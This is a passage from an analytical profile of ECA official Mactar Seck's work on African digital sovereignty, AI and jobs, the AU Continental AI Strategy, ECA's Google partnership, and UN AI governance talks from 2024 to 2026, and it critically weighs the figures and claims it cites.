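Kane and Ba had asked whether states could claim sovereignty while they still lacked the means. Seck conceded most of the point, saying that Africa had only 0.1 per cent of global platforms and less than 1 per cent of technology research. (ECA's 2026 report gives a similar figure for Africa's share of world research spending in all fields, about 1.3 per cent.) "You have to start somewhere," he replied. He said governments now understood the problem, and ECA was helping them with training, intellectual property and regulation. This is a fair defence of trying, but it does not settle the question of sovereignty, because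 governments do not become less dependent by recognising that they are dependent.

In both the English and French versions of the interview, Seck makes the bold prediction that Africa will be able to claim digital sovereignty by 2030. The English version describes that date as "when the Sustainable Development Goals are achieved". In the French version, *La CEA bâtit les bases d'une économie numérique africaine créatrice d'innovations*, Seck (2024) gives the date as "avant 2030, à la fin des objectifs" (before 2030, at the end of the goals), which refers to the goals' deadline without implying that the world will meet them. The interview was probably in French, so the English may make him sound more optimistic than he was.

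Less than four years before that date, ECA found Africa far from it. In *CoM 2026, Committee of Experts*, Keita (2026), ECA's deputy executive secretary, told officials that the continent had less than 1 per cent of the world's data centres. Most African data was therefore stored abroad, including sensitive medical, financial and security records. Keita also listed dependence on imported hardware, software and cloud services, which local data centres alone would not end.

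The draft ministerial statement attributes the 1 per cent figure to a post on the blogging site Medium, which is a surprisingly weak source. The figure is also based on the number of data centres, which is a poor guide to computing power because one large site can have more than dozens of small ones combined. Bafana, in *UNECA Warns Africa Risks Remaining Uncompetitive, Urges AI Adoption*, changed it to a share of "capacity", which is a different measure. But Africa has about a fifth of the world's people, so the shortage would still be very large even if the true share were three or four times higher.

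How far this counts against Seck depends on what sovereignty requires. His forecast has almost no chance if a state must own the machines. A state that needs only enforceable control over its data could store some of it abroad under strong contracts and keep the encryption keys at home. Local storage doesn't guarantee control, because a data centre in Nairobi or Lagos may belong to an American or Chinese company that answers to its own government. Seck set no threshold, and under a loose enough definition any state can claim sovereignty. A more useful definition would require that a government could change suppliers or keep essential services running if a foreign company withdrew, and most African states are very unlikely to meet it by 2030.

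He also switched between national and continental sovereignty. The draft statement invites countries to plan shared regional data centres, which makes economic sense because few of them could fill or power a large one alone. But a small state would then depend less on an American company and more on a neighbour. It might prefer the neighbour, especially under a common AU framework, but would need guarantees about access to its data in a dispute.

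### Jobs for a young continent

Seck was optimistic about AI and employment because of Africa's population, but always on the condition that governments trained their young people in AI and other new technologies. If they did, he argued, companies would invest and the continent would play a key role in the world economy. ECA planned to connect schools and train 100,000 young people in 14 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #8 AFRICAN UNION OPEN FORUM 2024* (2024). According to the same summary, he said Africa needed to create 625 million jobs by 2030. That is roughly the size of the continent's entire present workforce, so the figure is probably some other total that was mistaken for new jobs, either by Seck or in the summary. Even a much smaller jobs target would far exceed the number of people ECA planned to train.

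His evidence that AI would supply these jobs was thin. In June 2025 he cited an ECA platform listing about 2,400 African AI innovations. By the following February, speakers at the webinar described in ECA's *AI and jobs in Africa* (2026) were using the same number for AI-focused organisations. Neither figure measures how many people AI employs, because an innovation may be a prototype and an organisation may have two employees.

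At the Riyadh session, Seck also had an ECA researcher present a statistical study of 15 African countries over 23 years. She used a fixed-effects regression, which compares each country with itself over time, and found that better digital access went with a higher score on the UN's Human Development Index. Energy supply and the quality of institutions mattered too. This supports Seck's view that digital and energy policy should go together. But the index measures health, education and living standards, not employment, and the study did not cover AI separately. The link may also run partly in the other direction, because countries that become richer buy more phones.

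ECA was more worried about automation in 2026 than Seck had been in these interviews. In its economic report, ECA warns of lost jobs, wider inequality and workers with the wrong skills. Keita explained that technology tends to destroy jobs quickly and create them slowly, often in other industries or places. A clerk who loses her job this year gains little from a data centre that opens in another country in 2030. The draft ministerial statement therefore includes a request that governments pay to retrain displaced workers, which was not part of Seck's argument.

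Keita still expected a net gain worldwide, with AI and automation creating 170 million jobs by 2030 and displacing 92 million. ECA took the forecast from the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, but the Forum's totals cover all major labour-market changes, including ageing populations and the move to clean energy. The Forum attributed only 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the lost ones to AI and information processing, so ECA had much weaker evidence for an AI jobs boom than Keita presented.

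Seck's optimism has some support. Pedro Conceição, who helped write the UN's *Human Development Report*, said in ECA's *Africa can benefit from Artificial Intelligence, but must first develop its infrastructure* (2024) that AI was more likely in sub-Saharan Africa than in other regions to assist workers rather than replace them. This is plausible because so many people there farm or trade informally. It is less reassuring for a government that hopes to employ graduates in call centres and back offices, where the work is easier to automate.

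The larger obstacle is schooling. According to ECA's 2026 report, 13 per cent of ten-year-olds in Africa can follow a simple written story, and enrolment in higher education is 9 per cent, compared with 42 per cent worldwide. Seck was right to make training the condition for everything else, but the training would have to start in primary school, and most of the benefit would come well after 2030.

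Seck does not appear to have spoken publicly about loss of control over AI systems or other catastrophic risks from AI. His farewell lecture in May 2026 covered "seven major risks" to Africa's technological future, but ECA did not list them in its announcement. The dangers he named elsewhere were cybercrime, terrorism, misinformation and threats to the stability of states.

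## From advice to continental policy and UN talks, 2024 to 2026

Seck contributed to the AU's Continental AI Strategy, the main text on AI that African governments have agreed to collectively. The AU's Executive Council of foreign ministers adopted it in Accra in July 2024. In his last two years at ECA, Seck also helped to prepare African positions for UN talks on digital policy and AI.

### The Continental AI Strategy

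The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) sets five aims for African states: to use AI for development, particularly in farming, health, education and public services; to reduce its risks; to build infrastructure, data and skills; to attract public and private investment; and to cooperate with one another and the rest of the world. It then lists fifteen areas of action, including support for start-ups and technical standards for safety.

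Much of this matches what Seck told governments. The strategy's list of missing capabilities starts with reliable electricity, broadband, data centres and computing power, much as his did. But it covers harm in far more detail than he did, including biased data, surveillance, deepfakes, the loss of indigenous knowledge, and legal liability when an AI system takes over a human task. The AU Commission, the union's permanent staff, is to hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security and set up an expert group on how AI affects peace on the continent.

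Seck's name appears once, in the acknowledgements, where the African Union thanks about 45 people for "substantive contributions and inputs". It lists Seck and a colleague, Dereje Ashenafi, for ECA, and Eric Armel Ndoumba, the president of ARCAI, as a member of the AU's working group on AI. Amani Abou-Zeid, then the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, led the work, and Souhila Amazouz, a digital policy officer, oversaw coordination of the technical team. The Commission singled out UNESCO, not ECA, for its technical support.

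Seck contributed to the strategy, but the document does not attribute any passage or idea to him. On its AI website, ECA presents the strategy as a collaboration with the AU Commission but does not say what ECA contributed. It also describes the strategy as a plan for generative AI, although the strategy is broader than that.

The AU left most of the work for later. It asked its Commission for a five-year implementation plan and asked member states to write national AI strategies and fund them domestically. In the African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, African researchers have since complained that initiatives tend to start from nothing, then run out of funds and collapse at this stage, after which the next one repeats the cycle. They partly blame continental frameworks that nobody has a clear mandate to enforce.

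### How ECA helps a government write a strategy

ECA's work in Chad in May 2026 shows how a state can turn continental policy into national policy. The government wanted a data governance strategy in line with the AU's Data Policy Framework. ECA's *Chad joins Africa’s unified data governance and AI readiness movement* (2026) describes nine days of activity in N'Djamena, which ECA ran with Chad's telecommunications ministry and support from the European Union and GIZ, Germany's development agency.

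ECA's team began with a three-day assessment of Chad's existing laws, institutions and technical systems. From 18 to 20 May, 45 participants took a course on data policy, data protection, infrastructure, data sharing and the public value of data. The officials among them also did an AI readiness exercise, identifying what their institutions could already do, what they lacked and which kinds of support should come first. At a workshop on the last day, the preliminary findings were discussed with officials from the presidency, parliament, the ministries and the agencies for telecoms, cybersecurity, statistics and identity.

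This order makes sense because officials who have just taken a course can better question a consultant's findings. Including so many institutions also helps with data, since a ministry of health and an identity agency may each hold records the other needs. But three days is a short time to assess a country's data systems, and officials' assessments of their own institutions are more useful for planning training than for measuring ability.

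ECA's headline was premature too. The workshop ended only the first phase of the work, and Chad had not yet adopted a strategy. The strategy it was preparing was for data, with AI added to the training. Sonia Essobmadje spoke for ECA, which did not quote or mention Seck, so the Chad project is better evidence of ECA's method than of his personal advice.

Some of ECA's help is more practical. ECA says that since 2019 it has recruited consultants for Ethiopia's digital identity programme and helped the programme obtain a licence for software that checks the quality of biometric data. In Botswana, it wrote rules on staff, equipment and risk for running the SmartBots Lab, a workspace for technology entrepreneurs. A software licence is a modest contribution, but its effect is easier to check than a strategy's, because people can see whether the identity programme uses the software.

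### Google as a teacher

The readiness exercise in Chad came with an introduction to the Government AI Campus, a free learning platform for public officials that grew out of ECA's partnership with Google. The two organisations signed a memorandum in 2024 covering AI policy research, digital training, cybersecurity and online trade. They planned to give African policymakers and regulators research on "policy blueprints" and regulatory frameworks for AI and cloud computing, both of which Google sells.

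In May 2025 they announced a course called AI Sprinters (full title *Capturing the Economic Opportunity of AI in Emerging Markets*) for members of parliament and key ministries. ECA (2025) said the course would teach the basics of AI and cloud technology, how to assess a country's readiness, and how to develop responsible AI policies. It was meant to address barriers that ECA listed as poor infrastructure, a shortage of skills and "lack of regulatory clarity".

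Seck commented on the partnership that November, when Google's vice president for government affairs in emerging markets, Doron Avni, visited Addis Ababa for a review. The visit included a workshop on how ECA staff could use AI. ECA (2025) reported that Seck told them the training was "not just a routine exercise" but a basic part of ECA's mission to improve its workforce's skills and Africa's digital readiness. He was talking about ECA employees, so the remark doesn't show what he thinks about Google training the officials who may have to regulate it.

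There is a good case for the courses. Many African ministries have few AI specialists, and a member of parliament who doesn't know what a cloud contract involves will struggle to question one. Google knows the technology well and provides the platform for free, and officials who refuse the training on principle might not get any elsewhere.

ECA counts the people reached but has not shown how much they learned, and its counts are hard to follow. In May 2025 it said that the partnership's robotics programme had reached nearly 9,000 students in 14 countries. By November the figure was more than 40,000 in the same number of countries. ECA may have started including students taught by trained teachers.

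The larger worry is which subjects a supplier leaves out. A course on economic opportunity will naturally explain how to adopt AI, but a regulator also needs to know how to inspect a company's system, when to refuse a contract, and how to move public data to a competitor. Google has less reason to teach these skills well, even if its instructors are honest. ECA's announcements mention no independent review of the course or second teacher, such as a data protection authority or a university, who might fill the gaps.

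ECA claimed as an achievement that its "shared AI policy-making advocacy" with Google had contributed directly to the Cotonou Declaration, the position on digital policy that African states adopted in Benin in May 2025. ECA may have been flattering a partner, and it did not identify any clause that Google had influenced. But if the claim is accurate, a company with a large interest in African digital rules helped shape what African governments asked for at the UN. That would be a more serious conflict of interest than a joint training course.

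Google's charitable arm also gave $750,000 for a Regional Data Commons, which will combine African public statistics using Google's technology. The project could be very useful to statistical offices whose systems can't exchange data. But it adds to the dependence on foreign technology that Seck wanted African states to reduce, unless they can later run the system without Google.

### The Global Digital Compact and WSIS+20

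African governments started preparing for the UN talks well before the AU had an AI strategy. In July 2023 ECA brought representatives of 32 states to Cape Town to agree on what they wanted from the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation then under negotiation. The meeting produced ECA's *Draft policy declaration on the African contribution to the global digital compact* (2023). UN member states adopted the compact in September 2024 and committed to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

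The compact overlapped with WSIS, whose twenty-year review, WSIS+20, was due in 2025. ECA organised the African part of the review in Cotonou, and Seck explained the process at the IGF in Norway that June. He said WSIS policy should include companies, universities, parliaments and civil society as well as governments. He also pointed out that African states now had many frameworks to follow: the AU's digital transformation strategy, WSIS, the compact, a model law on cybersecurity and the AI strategy. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said, "We need to monitor all this initiative across the continent," so that governments would know where the gaps were.

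Others at the session had reached much the same view. Jimson Olufuye, speaking for the private sector, praised ECA's continental reviews but said that reviews were missing at the national level, where governments have to do the work. South Africa had held a national review two weeks earlier, and he wanted other countries to do the same. Benin's representative said that the Cotonou Declaration proposed a yearly African Digital Performance Index to measure broadband, skills, cybersecurity and inclusion.

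Two days later, at the AU's own session, Seck named policy fragmentation as the first of Africa's four main digital challenges. He said ECA's role was to work with the AU Commission on the common rules the continent needed for a single digital market. A member of the audience replied, in effect, that the organisations doing this work were part of the problem. ECA, the AU Commission, Smart Africa and others each promote their own frameworks, so two neighbouring countries can accept advice on harmonisation and still end up with incompatible laws. According to Digital Watch's report of the session, Seck also conceded that there is no means of implementing the forum's recommendations, because nobody is obliged to act on them.

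WSIS+20 concluded at the UN General Assembly in December 2025. Its resolution extended the WSIS mandate to 2035 and brought the Global Digital Compact into the same process, according to ECA's *Africa Regional Consultation on the WSIS+20 Outcomes Implementation*. This addressed some of the duplication Seck had described, although AI still had a separate forum.

### From Addis Ababa to Geneva

That forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. It is open to every member state and cannot make binding decisions. Before the forum's first session, ECA and its sister commission for Western Asia held a regional dialogue in Addis Ababa in April 2026. Seck moderated the regional dialogue with Federica Falomi of the UN Technology Bank, which supports the poorest countries. He was also one of three people who gave closing remarks.

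The two ambassadors who would chair the Geneva meeting, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, joined online. The twelve panellists included officials from Egypt, the UN and a West African development bank, as well as a Nigerian academic and the founder of a South African coding school for girls. Mandry Ntshani, a South African science official, had the programme slot reserved for the Addis Ababa Declaration on AI governance.

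ECA's aims for the meeting indicate what it wanted the declaration to achieve, though delegates may have changed the emphasis. ECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* lists these aims, which include closing gaps in capacity, protecting human rights, keeping AI under human oversight, and promoting open-source software and open AI models. Most of them closely follow the General Assembly's list of topics for Geneva, which the United Nations gives on its page for the Dialogue. ECA added digital sovereignty, which it placed beside human rights, and harmonisation of rules across regions. It left out the General Assembly's reference to high-performance computing, which is odd because Africa has so little of it.

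More than 3,000 people attended the Geneva meeting on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN's office for digital technologies lists in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI is promising for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
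- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring the different efforts together.

The African meeting's concerns about capacity, rights and compatible rules all appear here. This is weak evidence of African influence, and even weaker evidence of Seck's, because the General Assembly's mandate already included the same subjects months before the Addis Ababa meeting. Digital sovereignty, ECA's main addition, is not among the four areas.

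African researchers had asked for much more. The African Observatory on Responsible AI wanted a global fund for computing power in poorer countries, a convention on AI and human rights with firm prohibitions, and a way for people to get redress when an AI system in another country harms them. It asked for fair wages for data workers and action against child labour in the mines that supply AI hardware. It also wanted the UN to pay for African participants to attend meetings, because requiring people to fund themselves favours established organisations.

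The Observatory advised the Dialogue against detailed, prescriptive rules so that African states could design their own, but later asked the UN to mandate enforceable minimum standards. These requests don't fit together perfectly, though both are possible if the minimum is short and clear. The hard part would be getting states to agree on what belongs in it. The Observatory's consultation included a Meta employee, so company involvement in African policy work isn't limited to ECA.

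Five civil society coalitions were more specific about prohibitions. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they wanted the co-chairs to name uses of AI that need a ban or moratorium, including mass biometric surveillance, harmful social scoring, systems that enable lethal force, and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also called for mandatory assessments of environmental harm and help with visas, and complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in the discussions. CIPESA, the African digital rights group, published a call for a "CERN for AI", a public computing network modelled on the jointly funded European physics laboratory.

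None of the four areas of convergence includes a ban, a computing facility or a sum of money. The co-chairs had a figure available, since UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, as reported in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. Their caution is understandable, because a summary of what 163 delegations broadly accept will leave out anything a powerful state opposes. As a result, African governments gained recognition of their needs in Geneva but no commitment they could hold anyone to.

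Attending may still be worthwhile. More than half of the written suggestions before the meeting came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which is a change from forums that a few rich countries dominate. The main proposal from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that this could not counter the technological dominance of the United States and China, but could help other countries strengthen their position by acting together.

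For African states, acting together would mean using the AU's strategy as a common starting point. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) argues that without it they will keep negotiating one by one with larger powers, which can offer each a separate deal. The think tank also wants independent domestic bodies to oversee AI, because governments often regulate the same systems they use. Seck's case for sovereignty was mostly about foreign control, but a state could win that argument in Geneva and still use AI to watch its own citizens without any court or regulator to stop it.

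### The farewell lecture and the 2035 roadmap

Seck gave his farewell lecture, "From Opportunity to Risk: Are We Prepared for Africa's Technological Revolution?", between the Addis Ababa and Geneva meetings. He reviewed the continent's digital growth and ECA's part in it, then discussed seven risks, which ECA did not name in its summary. He also talked about the gap between what governments put in their policies and what they deliver. He ended with the commitments he thought Africa needed and priorities for ECA over the next decade. There is also a video of the event, ECA's *Farewell Lecture & Tribute*.

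ECA's *Mactar’s Farewell Lecture Agenda* gave Seck 40 minutes and seven discussants five minutes each. Some were well placed to explain why delivery falls short. Philip Thigo is the Kenyan president's envoy on technology, Lacina Koné runs Smart Africa, and Muhammadou Kah, a Gambian ambassador, had chaired the UN's commission on science and technology. The others were Alison Gillwald of the University of Cape Town; Moubarack Lo, head of the Emergence Institute; Salma Abbasi of the consultancy eWorldwide Group; and Olufuye, who had pointed out the missing national reviews a year earlier.

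On 1 July 2026, ECA addressed the problem of delivery by presenting the Africa 2035 Digital Implementation Roadmap in Addis Ababa. The roadmap turns the 127 operative paragraphs of the WSIS+20 resolution into nine fields of work, including AI. Governments would carry it out in phases and report their progress on a single template with common indicators. ECA (2026) did not name Seck in its announcement, but the template comes close to the joint monitoring he had called for in Norway. It would also address part of Olufuye's complaint, since each government would have to examine its own record.

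ECA's *Regional Consultation on WSIS+20 Outcomes Implementation* (2026) reports that participants agreed Africa should judge its digital progress by action and results, "not by the number of policies adopted". They also recognised ECA's "primary role" in monitoring. Having one body monitor progress should reduce duplicate reporting, but ECA cannot make a government fill in the template or correct an answer that overstates its progress. Ministries without enough staff to carry out a policy may also be unable to measure its results.

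The meeting's message on AI was still general. It called for coordinated African governance, shared principles, ethical safeguards and the capacity to use AI responsibly, but gave no date or source of funding. The roadmap was unfinished, and participants asked for a final version that took their comments into account.
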